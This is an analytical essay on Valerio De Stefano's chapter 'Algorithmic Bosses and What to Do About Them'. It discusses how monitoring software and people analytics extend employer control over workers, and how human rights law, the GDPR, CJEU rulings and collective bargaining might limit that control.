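# Valerio De Stefano's "Algorithmic Bosses and What to Do About Them"

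## What is the chapter, and which debate does it answer?

*Algorithmic Bosses and What to Do About Them* (2020) is a book chapter by the labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano on software that does the work of a manager. Springer published it in Marino and Monaca's *Economic and Policy Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by researchers from Italian and foreign universities. De Stefano was an officer of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, from 2014 to 2017. When the chapter came out, he was a research professor of labour law at KU Leuven in Belgium. In January 2022 he moved to Toronto, where Osgoode Hall Law School's profile lists him as a full professor.

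De Stefano's thesis starts from the employment contract. Anyone who signs one accepts the employer's *managerial prerogatives*, which are legal powers to give orders, monitor work and punish disobedience or poor work without asking for fresh consent each time. A warehouse supervisor who sends a packer to another aisle is using one of these powers. *Algorithmic management*, which De Stefano mostly calls "management-by-algorithm", is the use of software, with or without AI, to do some or all of a manager's work. It extends the employer's powers further than human supervision could. For example, Amazon's warehouse system guides each worker to the next item and measures how fast she picks it. De Stefano wants human rights and data protection law to limit these expanded powers, but he relies most on *collective bargaining*, in which employers and trade unions negotiate an agreement on working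 conditions, such as a cap on picking targets.

The chapter is behind a paywall, except for its abstract, 86 notes and reference list. De Stefano's free essay from July 2020, *Algorithmic Bosses and How to Tame Them*, has the same four parts and nearly the same notes, and is the easiest introduction to the argument.

### How many jobs, and what kind

In 2013 the Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked in a working paper how susceptible jobs were to computerisation. Many estimates of how many workers machines would displace followed, while other researchers found flaws in the numbers or pointed to the jobs that new technology creates. De Stefano complains in the 2020 essay that this debate was overwhelmingly about the number of jobs, and that few people asked what would happen to workers who kept their jobs but had to work beside new machines and be managed by new software.

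In an earlier ILO working paper, *Negotiating the algorithm* (2018), De Stefano discussed the October 2017 cover of the *New Yorker*, which showed humanoid robots giving handouts to a human beggar. The article inside dealt at length with the jobs that remain after automation, so he asked why the artist had drawn a beggar. He thought the story of mass job loss had probably crowded out every other story. The fear of mass job loss is old. Bernicchia-Freeman (2023), in a review of *Your Boss Is an Algorithm*, describes two covers that one magazine ran more than fifty years apart. On the first, a displaced worker floats in front of an automated assembly line, and on the second, a giant robot arm drags an office worker away from his computer.

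De Stefano's complaint was fair as a description of the public debate. Adams-Prassl (2020), in *When Your Boss Comes Home*, an essay from the same symposium, also found that discussion of AI and work had until recently been mostly about job loss and substitution. Legal scholarship was further ahead. De Stefano's notes cite American law review articles from 2017 on worker surveillance and data-driven personnel decisions, which is presumably why he limits his complaint to the "mainstream debate". Algorithmic management has since become an ordinary policy topic. The University of Oxford's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) sets out eight options for legislators, including a ban on automated termination and compulsory impact assessments for algorithmic management.

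De Stefano's argument holds even if the forecasts of job loss are right. He accepts that losses could reach levels "unheard-of in the past", but some people will still be at work, and the law has to consider how software is used to manage them. Job loss and the treatment of workers also overlap as questions, because a program that rates staff or draws up shifts replaces part of a manager's job. Atkinson and Collins make a similar distinction in *Algorithmic Management*, where they say that employers increasingly use new technology for managerial functions rather than for production. Aloisi and De Stefano's later book, *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022), predicts that digital tools are more likely to replace managerial roles than to cause mass displacement, but the 2020 argument doesn't depend on that forecast about job numbers.

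### Two assumptions about technology

De Stefano calls the mainstream story *techno-deterministic*. Techno-determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to the results. In the mainstream story, the jobs of the future will be skilled and rewarding, machines will take over the dull and dangerous tasks, and governments should only train people and support those who lose out. De Stefano finds two assumptions behind this story.

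One optimistic claim is that technology will improve the jobs that survive. De Stefano grants that it will probably remove some unpleasant tasks, but argues that the same tools let managers watch and direct workers much more closely. His examples are mainly products and practices already on the market. Some involve *electronic performance monitoring*, the recording of workers' activity by digital means. Crossover, which sells software for supervising remote staff, advertised a tool that combines screenshots, keyboard activity and webcam photos into a timecard every ten minutes. Others involve *people analytics*, in which large sets of data about workers replace supervisors' judgement in personnel decisions. In 2008 a firm called Cataphora marketed a system that searched corporate email for "idea generators"; when the recession came, personnel managers began their layoffs with the people who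 had scored badly. *Platform work*, which is assigned by an app or website, combines many of these practices. An algorithm assigns a food courier her next delivery and also processes her speed and customers' ratings, and a bad score can shut her out of the app.

These cases refute the claim that technology always improves work, but they cannot show how often it makes work worse, and De Stefano does not claim that they do. He acknowledges that monitoring can prevent accidents and harassment, and that an accurate record can protect a worker who has to prove that she was diligent.

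The other assumption is that regulation is futile because the changes are inevitable, or harmful because it would slow innovation. De Stefano disputes the claim of futility, arguing that such regulation already exists. Many countries impose a duty of *information and consultation* before mass redundancies, including those that follow from automation. The employer must tell workers' representatives about the plan and hear their views, but does not need their agreement. According to the 2018 working paper, more than 60 countries have such procedures for collective redundancies.

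De Stefano's argument is weaker on whether labour regulation harms the economy. He writes that a detrimental economic impact "has not been proved", and cites studies that associate strong labour institutions with higher productivity and employment. But the causation could run the other way, since prosperous firms may find it easier to live with strong unions. The studies also concern dismissal law and industrial relations, not rules on how software may be used to manage workers. They give a reason to doubt that labour regulation is always costly, but they don't estimate what limits on algorithmic management would cost.

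Rogers (2020), in *The Law and Political Economy of Workplace Technological Change*, makes a deeper reply to determinism more directly than De Stefano does. Rogers argues that labour and employment laws already steer technology, because they give employers broad rights to collect workplace data, build new tools from it and install them, typically regardless of what workers prefer. If that is right, technology has no natural course of development for regulation to disturb. De Stefano takes a similar position, writing in the *Introduction* (2019) to a collection of articles on automation and labour that the effects of these technologies on work depend on policy choices and are not just their "natural" result.

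### From blog post to book chapter

The chapter began as a blog post, *Negotiating the algorithm*, which De Stefano published on 7 December 2017 after a few weeks of news about British rulings on Uber drivers and Deliveroo riders and strikes in Amazon's German and Italian warehouses. He called what they had in common "20th century Taylorism reloaded", after the system of factory management that timed each of a worker's movements. The post already made most of his later proposals: limits on data collection, human responsibility for whatever the software suggests, and collective agreements about algorithms. It also proposed letting workers carry good ratings from one platform to another, but neither the 2018 working paper nor the 2020 chapter includes this idea.

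The ILO published the working paper in 2018. De Stefano also posted a manuscript of *Negotiating the Algorithm* (2018) online that May and last revised it in June 2019. The journal version, *Negotiating the algorithm* (2019), runs to 32 pages in a special issue of the *Comparative Labor Law and Policy Journal* that De Stefano edited. He had announced the issue in a blog post, *Machines aren't only coming for your job, but for much more* (2019), describing its subject as the "neglected side of the debate". The chapter and its twin essay each include a note that they draw on the journal article.

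Much of the material added between 2018 and 2020 concerns the *GDPR*, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 and governs what an employer may do with data such as the location of a driver's van.

| Subject | 2018 working paper | 2020 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights for robots | A full section | One clause |
| The employer's legal powers | A full section on their history and economic function | A short passage at the end of the part on monitoring |
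| Basic income | Opens the fifth section | Opens the third part, little changed |
| Dismissal without a stated reason | A passage on how it makes intrusive monitoring harder to resist | Absent |
| Discrimination | Programmers' biases and flawed data | Adds CV screening that copies past hiring, and proxies such as postcodes or career breaks |
| GDPR | The option of special national rules for employment | Adds the weaknesses of the rule on solely automated decisions |

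The GDPR restricts *solely automated decisions*, which software makes without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A dismissal would qualify if a productivity tracker issued it by itself. The essay cites a 2019 report in *The Verge* that Amazon's system could do this, and adds in a note that, according to Amazon, supervisors can override it.

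The new passages make the essay more useful to a practising lawyer, but the cuts weaken it. De Stefano's whole case depends on the claim that employment law itself gives power to employers, and the pages that established this are gone. The essay still refers to "the legal structure of employment contracts and regulation discussed above", though very little of that discussion remains. The chapter's reference list also omits the historians of master and servant law and the economist Ronald Coase, on whom the 2018 section relied. Readers who want the foundation of the argument have to go back to the working paper.

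The chapter's abstract is also out of date. It still includes wording from 2018 about addressing "the detrimental effects on workers of awarding legal capacity" to robots. But the notes cite none of the specialist sources for that discussion, either on the legal responsibility of machines or on Sophia, the humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017. The abstract also omits basic income, which five of the notes cover. De Stefano most likely reused an old abstract and cut the wrong sentence.

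*Electronic personality* is a legal status that would give robots rights and obligations of their own. A draft report for the European Parliament proposed it in 2016 for the most sophisticated autonomous machines, and its rapporteur compared it to the legal personality of companies. In the working paper, De Stefano objected that owners could use the status to avoid liability, as some people already abuse the corporate form, and could leave an injured worker with no meaningful redress. He also feared for the dignity of people who work next to such machines. Unlike a company, a robot is physically present among workers who are already under orders, and if it has rights too, those workers risk looking like mere cogs. The liability objection is stronger because it builds on known abuses, while he supports the dignity objection with little evidence beyond a report that automation increases feelings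 of alienation. From this argument, the 2020 essay keeps the rule that humans must remain accountable for any decision affecting workers, even if the law one day recognises electronic persons.

De Stefano has kept to the chapter's main thesis in later work. Aloisi and De Stefano (2025), in *AI at Work, Algorithmic Bosses, and the Ambivalence of Automation*, argue that algorithmic systems amplify managerial prerogatives and that existing safeguards are inadequate. De Stefano (2026), in *Labour Law, Technology, and the Attack on the Rules-Based-Order*, treats the issue as constitutional and democratic as well as economic.

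### The order of the argument

The 2020 chapter begins with a diagnosis, then turns to the legal basis and finally to remedies. De Stefano argues that monitoring software and people analytics intrude on private life, can reproduce discrimination while appearing objective, and enlarge the power that the employment contract already gives employers to direct, monitor and discipline workers. Because that power comes from the law and not only from workers' need for money, he argues, even a guaranteed basic income would not remove the need to restrain it.

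De Stefano finds the legal basis in human rights, chiefly the right to private life, and in European data protection law, which he considers necessary but too weak by itself. He gives special weight to *enabling rights*, which help workers obtain and enforce their other rights. The main one is freedom of association. For example, a driver who suspects that an app miscalculates her pay can do little alone, but a union can compare the records of hundreds of drivers and bring a claim.

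De Stefano bases the remedies on a principle from a 2017 opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. The principle, *human-in-command*, means that people keep control of machines at all times and remain legally accountable for decisions the machines suggest. If software marks a picker as too slow, a manager has to review the warning before it takes effect and answer for it afterwards. Legislation would set the general framework, and unions and employers would negotiate the details for each sector and workplace. De Stefano has called this bargaining "negotiating the algorithm" since the first blog post.

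## Why does De Stefano see algorithmic management as an extension of employer control?

De Stefano argues that employment law already gives employers the authority they need to manage workers by software. Software lets them use that authority more often and in more detail. If the law limits employers' powers to protect workers' dignity, he argues, it needs stronger limits when those powers grow. The legal basis for this argument is in the fourth section of the 2018 working paper.

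### Where the power comes from

Employment law protects workers, but De Stefano points out that it also gives employers three powers over them: to assign tasks and issue orders, to monitor whether workers carry them out, and to sanction careless work or disobedience. In many countries, being subject to these powers makes a worker an employee rather than a self-employed contractor, and so qualifies her for the law's protection. Common-law countries call this test "control" and civil-law countries call it "subordination". France's Cour de Cassation, for example, looks for an employer who can give instructions, supervise the work and penalise a worker who fails to do it.

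The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 why a firm would want this authority. If a shop had to hire someone on the open market each time a delivery needed unpacking, it would have to find a person, agree a price and enforce the deal every time. An employment contract replaces these negotiations with a single agreement, after which a manager can tell the employee what to do, even in situations that neither side foresaw.

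The Italian jurist Ludovico Barassi described the legal side of this in 1915. He wrote that an employer's command does not need the worker's actual consent, because she has already committed herself in the contract to submit. She may still refuse an unlawful or unreasonable order, but within those limits the employer decides alone.

De Stefano uses history to argue that employers' power over workers comes from law and not just from bargaining strength. Neither Coase nor Barassi shows this, and an employer with fifty applicants for every job could get plenty of obedience without legal help. The Master and Servant Acts of nineteenth-century Britain, and older laws like them, allowed courts to cut wages and to imprison servants for "misdemeanour, miscarriage or ill behaviour". Refusing to work was a crime. Britain's colonies had similar laws, and in continental Europe the *livret du travail*,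 a worker's passbook, stopped people from changing jobs without their employer's consent. The labour lawyers Simon Deakin and Gillian Morris, on whom De Stefano relies, trace the modern duties of obedience and fidelity to this legislation in many cases. Courts now read those duties into employment contracts as implied terms.

This history is good evidence that legislators helped build the employer's authority. It is weaker evidence about how much of that authority depends on the law today, since most people probably follow instructions at work because they need the job. But De Stefano only needs to claim that bargaining strength does not fully explain the employer's authority, and the legal tests for who counts as an employee support that claim on their own.

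He then borrows an idea from the French labour lawyer Alain Supiot, who described employment law as ambivalent. It gives one person power over another's physical and mental activity, but must also reconcile that power with the dignity democratic societies owe everyone. On this view, limiting the employer's power is one of the law's essential functions, not an intrusion into a private bargain. It follows that the limits should grow as that power grows. Someone who thinks employment law was already too restrictive in 1990 will not accept this last step.

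### From the warehouse to the home office

An Amazon warehouse picker is subject to all three powers, and software plays a part in each. She follows a device to the next item because Amazon stores its goods apparently at random and she can't rely on knowing where things are. The same system records how fast she works. In *What if your boss was an algorithm?*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl (then publishing as Prassl) quotes the rule for sanctions at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse. The system issued warnings about slow or poor work without input from supervisors. After two final written warnings, or six written warnings in total within twelve months, it generated a termination notice.

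Amazon replied that supervisors can override the process, which De Stefano mentions only in a footnote. He has no figures on how often they cancelled the notices, so it is unclear whether the software only drafted decisions that people took or the override was a formality. The case shows that Amazon had automated every step up to a dismissal, which is already a large change, but not that workers lost their jobs without anyone having a say.

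Employers closely supervised workers long before they had software. De Stefano cites the historian David Landes, who found that owners began to gather workers in factories before they had machines to put there, because people who worked at home were hard to supervise. Ford's Social Department investigated how the company's car workers lived. But a foreman can only watch one part of the floor at a time, while wearable devices can log every worker's movements and breaks by the minute.

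Office staff are subject to the same kind of monitoring. Crossover's ten-minute timecards track a remote worker roughly as the scanner tracks a picker, and she and her manager can both look through them in a shared logbook. *Sociometric badges*, which employees wear at work, record where they go and analyse the pitch of their voices to estimate their mood, without recording what they say. Interguard, a web-filtering program, reports an employee's browsing history even when she is not on the company's network. De Stefano took much of this from vendors' websites and press reports, so it is evidence of what employers could buy in 2020, not of how many bought it or what happened to their staff.

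The head of the company that sells Interguard, a program for monitoring employees, likened employees to a teenager who comes home late and hasn't done the homework. De Stefano compares this to an 1884 decision of the Tennessee Supreme Court, which did not object to an employer telling employees where to shop, since a father could give his children the same order. The comparison illustrates well his point that the law accepted this paternal attitude long before monitoring software existed.

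In the 2020 essay, De Stefano adds a phrase that the matching passage of the working paper lacks. He writes that monitoring software and people analytics may bring about a "genetic variation" in the employer's powers, because they are "upgrading" those powers beyond anything known before. The two metaphors don't quite fit together, since an upgrade suggests more of the same power and a genetic variation suggests a different one. He most likely means that a large enough change in degree becomes a change in kind. The employer's right to monitor work covered little more than the work when a foreman walked past twice a day, but with a monitoring badge it can extend to a worker's friendships and moods. Barassi's account of consent makes this more troubling, because the worker agreed once, at the start, to a power whose later reach she could not have known.

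### Would a secure income be enough?

A universal basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone, with or without a job. Technology entrepreneurs have proposed it as an answer to job losses from automation, and some labour advocates support it. De Stefano leaves open whether it is a good idea, but he objects to what some of its free-market supporters might conclude, that governments could then repeal much of employment law. They might argue that a basic income would raise people's *reservation wage*, the lowest wage they would accept, so workers would no longer need the law to make up for their weak bargaining position.

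De Stefano replies that income protects workers "on the market", while employment law also protects them "on the job". A picker with a basic income still has to follow the scanner's instructions during her shift, and her employer keeps the right to time her. Unlike a monthly payment, rules on working hours, discrimination and privacy restrict how the employer may use that right.

An obvious objection is that workers can quit. If they can afford to leave, an employer who pushes them too hard will lose staff, and that threat alone may be enough to restrain managers. De Stefano mentions the effect on reservation wages but doesn't really address this objection. Evidence in his own working paper even supports it. He writes that people on temporary and casual contracts are reluctant to resist invasive supervision in case their contracts aren't renewed. If they keep quiet for fear of losing their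 income, a secure income should make some of them bolder.

But quitting is a crude remedy, because a worker has to give up the whole job to escape one bad practice, and a basic income would replace only part of most people's pay. She also can't leave over monitoring she doesn't know about, and if every warehouse in the region times its pickers the same way, she gains little by moving. A basic income would therefore probably reduce the worst abuses without replacing the rules. De Stefano's conclusion still holds, but he separates income from authority too sharply.

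### Benefits, and a narrow idea of efficiency

De Stefano accepts that monitoring can help workers as well as employers. He cites gains in safety, the protection of an accurate record, tools that help people concentrate, and wearables that could reduce stress. He doubts that data will correct the prejudices of individual supervisors, as some hope, because software can reproduce past discrimination.

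Prassl quotes the economist Abi Adams on Bank of America, where data from wearables suggested that employees were more productive when they took breaks together. After the bank extended shared breaks to everyone, performance rose by 23 per cent and the stress in workers' voices fell by 19 per cent. We can't tell from one company's before-and-after figures whether the breaks caused these changes. Still, the bank used voice analysis, which De Stefano finds highly invasive, to give people a better working day. Adams also reports that some studies link wearables and monitoring to more stress, and warns that employees may neglect the parts of a job that the software doesn't measure.

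De Stefano argues that a narrow measure of efficiency can hurt the business too. Scheduling software matches the number of staff to the expected number of customers, which makes shifts and incomes unstable. He cites the Stable Scheduling Study, a 2018 report on retail workers by Joan Williams and colleagues, which found that stable scheduling increases productivity and sales. He says the algorithms don't account for the hidden costs of unstable schedules, which presumably include training a replacement when a cashier quits over her shifts.

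This evidence concerns shops and schedules, so we can learn little from it about timing pickers or reading emails. If bad schedules lose money, employers have their own reason to drop them, which weakens De Stefano's case for a law. Where intense control is profitable, employers lack that reason, and he has to rely on the argument from dignity.

### Is "extension" the right word?

Prassl agrees that software concentrates control, but he thinks it also spreads responsibility so widely that it becomes hard to say who should answer for a decision. Employers have long tried to avoid responsibility, for example by writing contracts that call their employees self-employed. A court can overcome this legal obstacle by asking who really controls the work, but machine learning creates a technical one. The factors that determine the system's output keep changing as it takes in new data, so a few days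 after a dismissal it may be impossible to find out why the system selected that worker.

At Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, the software that increased the company's control over its pickers also gave it a defence against an allegation that it had dismissed a worker in retaliation for union activity. Amazon said that a neutral algorithm had found the worker's productivity too low, and that local managers had no input into the system, no control over it and no understanding of its details.

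Prassl adds that software can control people without giving orders. When an Uber driver tries to log off, she may see a message that demand is very high in her area and that she should keep earning. She is free to ignore it, but she may well drive for another hour, and a legal test based on instructions could miss this form of control. De Stefano's three powers are mostly about orders and obedience, so they fit warehouse work better than this kind of persuasion.

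None of this refutes De Stefano, who insists that people and their organisations must stay legally accountable for what the software suggests. The law can hold Amazon liable for a dismissal whether or not anyone in Baltimore understood it. But calling algorithmic management an "extension" of employer control makes it sound as if existing limits on that control only need to be extended too. Even a strict rule against dismissing people for union activity is hard to enforce if nobody can reconstruct why someone was dismissed.

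An employer's control can grow even as its managers lose power. Aloisi and De Stefano later wrote (in 2025) that managers and workers are "simultaneously augmented and disempowered", which seems to conflict with the claim that managerial power is growing. But the legal powers belong to the employer, usually a company, and a supervisor only uses them on its behalf. Head office can gain control over the pickers by taking discretion away from the people who used to supervise them. "Employer control" is therefore a better name for what is growing than "managerial prerogatives", although De Stefano generally uses the latter.

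Patents provide some indirect evidence that the technology is aimed at managers' work. Collodoro, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *AI Worker Management technologies in traditional industries*, analysed patents from 1975 to 2022 in car manufacturing, logistics, employment services and administrative support. They compared the text of the patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, and found that the most exposed professions were at the top of organisational hierarchies. This exposure does not necessarily mean that managers lose authority, since many patents never become products, and a tool that resembles part of a manager's job may simply help her do it. Collodoro and colleagues say that such tools currently complement managers' work more than they replace it.

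De Stefano says in a note to the 2020 essay that by artificial intelligence he means "narrow" systems that perform a single task, such as playing chess, and that no other type exists. That premise is now out of date. Nearly a third of workers in the EU use AI chatbots in their daily work, and the most common uses of AI range from writing and translation to data processing, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. But his argument doesn't depend on the premise. A GPS tracker or a program that takes screenshots needs no AI, and the employer has the same legal right to use them with or without it. More general systems strengthen the argument, because one program could read a worker's messages, evaluate her output and draft the warning letter.

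### How common is it, and what does it do to workers?

De Stefano had examples but no figures on how many people worked under such systems. Good surveys now exist, at least for Europe. The best design belongs to the European Working Conditions Survey 2024. As Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) describes it, this was a probability-based survey with more than 36,600 interviews in 35 countries. Eurofound is the EU's agency for research on working conditions. Its October report on the results, Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), is limited to employees in the EU:

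| What a computer program does | Share of EU employees who report it | Link with job strain |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors their performance | 19% | Among the strongest |
| Allocates their tasks | 18% | Weakest |
| Determines their working hours | 10% | Among the strongest |

*Job strain* occurs when the demands of a job exceed the worker's resources for meeting them, such as autonomy and support. Employees under algorithmic management generally reported more of it. Monitoring was the practice most consistently associated with poor health and well-being. Among workers already under job strain, those who were monitored reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement, though Eurofound calls the additional effect small. Automated scheduling, by contrast, seemed to slightly reduce the effects of strain on these workers.

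These results fit De Stefano's emphasis on monitoring and support his claim that it is not confined to low-paid manual work, since monitoring is especially common in finance and among clerical workers. But the results are correlations, and employers may install monitoring in jobs that were already stressful. The survey also did not ask whether a program had warned or dismissed anyone, so it does not cover the third power.

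The nearest evidence on that power comes from employers. A Flash Eurobarometer, an opinion poll for the EU institutions, covered small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42 per cent used AI or algorithmic management, 90 per cent said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. Almost half did not trust such systems with decisions about staff. If these answers are accurate, automatic termination notices are still rare and extreme. But employers have reasons to say that a human decides, and the poll excluded the largest companies, including Amazon.

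The figure of 42 per cent covers companies that use AI for any purpose, most commonly customer service. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 36 per cent of those users monitor performance with it, which comes to about 15 per cent of all the companies polled. The subtitle of Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) says that nearly half of employers distrust AI for staffing decisions "yet 42 per cent already use it", which reads as if they used it for those decisions. The article itself reports the figure correctly. It also describes a newer kind of pressure, in which employers expect more output because AI supposedly makes people faster, even when workers spend much of their time correcting its mistakes.

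Monitoring is far more common in online platform work. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) summarises a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority in which three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance, practices similar to Crossover's timecard.

The finding most relevant to De Stefano's argument comes from *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026), a study of digital monitoring and algorithmic management in ordinary jobs. Some forms were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern member states. In western Europe, the association with job quality was generally neutral. Mariscal De Gante Martin and colleagues infer that labour market institutions prevent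 the harm, though differences in the kinds of jobs or in how firms use the software might also explain part of the gap. If the inference is right, it supports De Stefano's view that the effects of these systems depend on the limits around the employer's power. It also suggests that existing limits in western Europe already provided much of the protection he wanted from new ones.

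## Can data protection and anti-discrimination law restrain an algorithmic boss?

De Stefano thinks data protection and anti-discrimination law can only partly restrain an algorithmic boss. Human rights law gives courts general tests for monitoring, and data protection law gives workers rights over information about them, but he argues that both need specific workplace standards to support them.

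### Labour rights as human rights

De Stefano treats labour rights as human rights because of the employer's managerial prerogatives. De Stefano writes in the 2020 essay that an essential function of human rights is to limit authority to preserve human dignity. Workers therefore need this protection against employers as well as the state.

If privacy is a human right, employers need a strong reason to restrict it and must do so proportionately. De Stefano contrasts this with the United States, where legislators tend to deal with one abuse at a time. Eighteen states had banned employers from demanding workers' social network passwords, but such a ban doesn't help someone whose employer photographs her through a webcam. He also prefers human rights to the principles of "ethical AI", which he finds much vaguer.

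His main example is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. A company had dismissed an employee for using the internet at work for private purposes, after reading his messages. The Court accepted that employers may monitor online activity, but only proportionately. In De Stefano's summary, national authorities have to consider:

- whether the employer notified employees that it might monitor their communications;
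- whether it had legitimate reasons for monitoring them and reading their content;
- whether it could have used less intrusive means;
- how extensive the monitoring was and how far it intruded on privacy, since reading messages is worse than recording when people sent them.

An employer can easily meet the first test by announcing the system. The third is more demanding. A firm that takes webcam photos every ten minutes would have to explain why it couldn't just look at the finished work. The distinction between content and other data works less well for sociometric badges, which intrude on privacy without recording any content. De Stefano quotes a warning from the EU's data protection authorities that such data can be just as invasive as content. His summary omits another factor in the judgment, the consequences of monitoring for the employee, which matter a great deal when software turns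 the data into disciplinary warnings.

*Algorithmic Bosses and What to Do About Them* cites one critic of the human-rights approach, the American labour lawyer Matthew Finkin. In the title of a 2019 essay, Finkin asks whether worker rights as human rights are a "regenerative reconception or rhetorical refuge". De Stefano recommends the essay in a note as an in-depth critical appraisal, but doesn't reply to it.

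The language of human rights would be a rhetorical refuge if labour lawyers retreated to it when unions were weak and it changed little at work. *Bărbulescu* is evidence against that charge, since the employee won and national courts now have tests to apply. The charge is stronger when the dispute is about the pace of work. A judge can't tell from the idea of dignity whether 300 items an hour is too many, and a proportionality test always leaves room for the employer's business reasons. De Stefano's best reply is that he counts collective bargaining as a human right too, so his approach includes a way for workers to negotiate the pace.

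### Why the GDPR is "no panacea"

In his 2020 essay, De Stefano calls the GDPR "no panacea in itself" and lists several weaknesses. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled on some of them, mostly in favour of people assessed by software.

De Stefano's first complaint, which drew on the legal scholars Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, was that EU law protected people less well against bad inferences than against false facts. Suppose an employer concludes from an applicant's poor credit history that she would be an unreliable worker. The history may be accurate but the conclusion wrong, perhaps because an illness caused the debts.

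The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency, improved their position. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but not how it weighted the data, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The Court held that such a score is itself a "decision" under Article 22 if the client draws strongly on it. According to the referring German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

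A firm that sells productivity scores to employers could be in the same position as SCHUFA if managers nearly always follow the scores. But the Court relied partly on a gap in protection that arises when three parties are involved, because the bank can't explain the score and the agency doesn't grant the loan. An employer that calculates its own scores doesn't create that gap, so the judgment may not apply to it in the same way. The Court also didn't create a general right to a correct inference.

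The exception for contracts worried De Stefano more. Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. He expected many workplace decisions to fall under the first exception. An employer with 5,000 applications for one job, for example, might say it can't choose anyone without software. In SCHUFA, the CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. But the court did not define how necessary the software must be, so De Stefano's objection stands. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would make the exception easier to use, because an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

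De Stefano cites the data protection authorities' view that consent is highly unlikely to justify processing data at work unless employees can refuse without adverse consequences. This protects workers from signing their rights away under pressure, but it only partly restrains employers, because they can often rely on the contract or on their legitimate interests instead.

De Stefano also asked in a note what "solely" would mean, since an employer might have someone approve whatever the software decided. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced this question in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without hearing their side. Uber said a team in Kraków investigated each case manually, but couldn't show that these reviews were much more than a formality. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, reports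 that the court called the reviews not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated. Uber then failed to comply fully, and a court imposed a penalty of €584,000 that October, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

On this reasoning, an employer in the EU couldn't avoid Article 22 just by saying that supervisors can override the system, as Amazon said of its American warehouses. The employer would need evidence that supervisors really investigate.

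Drivers are now trying to extend Article 22 from dismissals to everyday management. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a Dutch collective action on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries. The foundation alleges that Uber breaks the prohibition when software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides, and that no exception applies. The claimant's economists preliminarily estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The case could show whether the contract exception is as wide as De Stefano feared.

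### A right to an explanation, but by what standard?

When an employer relies on the contract exception or on consent to justify an automated decision, Article 22 of the GDPR still lets a worker ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. De Stefano argues that this right will be useless unless she can point to a standard that the decision violates. He borrows a phrase from Mittelstadt and Wachter to warn that Article 22 otherwise risks remaining "an empty shell".

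In 2020 it was unclear whether a worker could even find out why the software had decided against her. According to the title of a 2017 article cited in De Stefano's notes, a right to explanation does not exist in the GDPR. The CJEU settled the question the other way in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people subject to such decisions have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and why it produced that result.

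To satisfy this right, a company must explain intelligibly which of the person's data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, explains that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Amsterdam judges had already taken a similar approach to Uber and its competitor Ola. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that they largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms.

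But an explanation doesn't supply the missing standard. A warehouse might dismiss a picker and tell her that she averaged 280 items an hour and needed 300 to keep her job. She can check the count and challenge it if it is wrong. If it is right, and no law or agreement limits the target, she has little to argue even though she understands why she was dismissed. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that companies keep a public register of the algorithms they use to manage workers, but warns that transparency is not a "silver bullet".

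### Rules made for the workplace

De Stefano turns to Article 88 of the GDPR to give the regulation's protections more substance at work. It lets EU countries adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. The rules must include suitable measures to protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly in relation to monitoring systems. For example, a union and an employer could agree that managers may use location data to plan deliveries but not to discipline drivers.

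In *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (2023), the CJEU held that rules under Article 88 can't just repeat the GDPR. During the pandemic, the German state of Hesse asked pupils or their parents to consent to live video lessons, but didn't ask the teachers. It relied on a state law that permitted the processing of employees' data when this was necessary for the employment relationship. That law appeared only to repeat the GDPR. National courts must normally disregard rules that fail the article's conditions, unless the rules provide another valid legal basis for the processing.

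The CJEU reasoned that employment needs special rules because workers are subordinate to their employers, and De Stefano also starts from this subordination. But the court confirmed that countries can choose whether to adopt such rules. A country that adopts none doesn't breach Article 88, and its workers have to rely on the general rules that De Stefano found inadequate.

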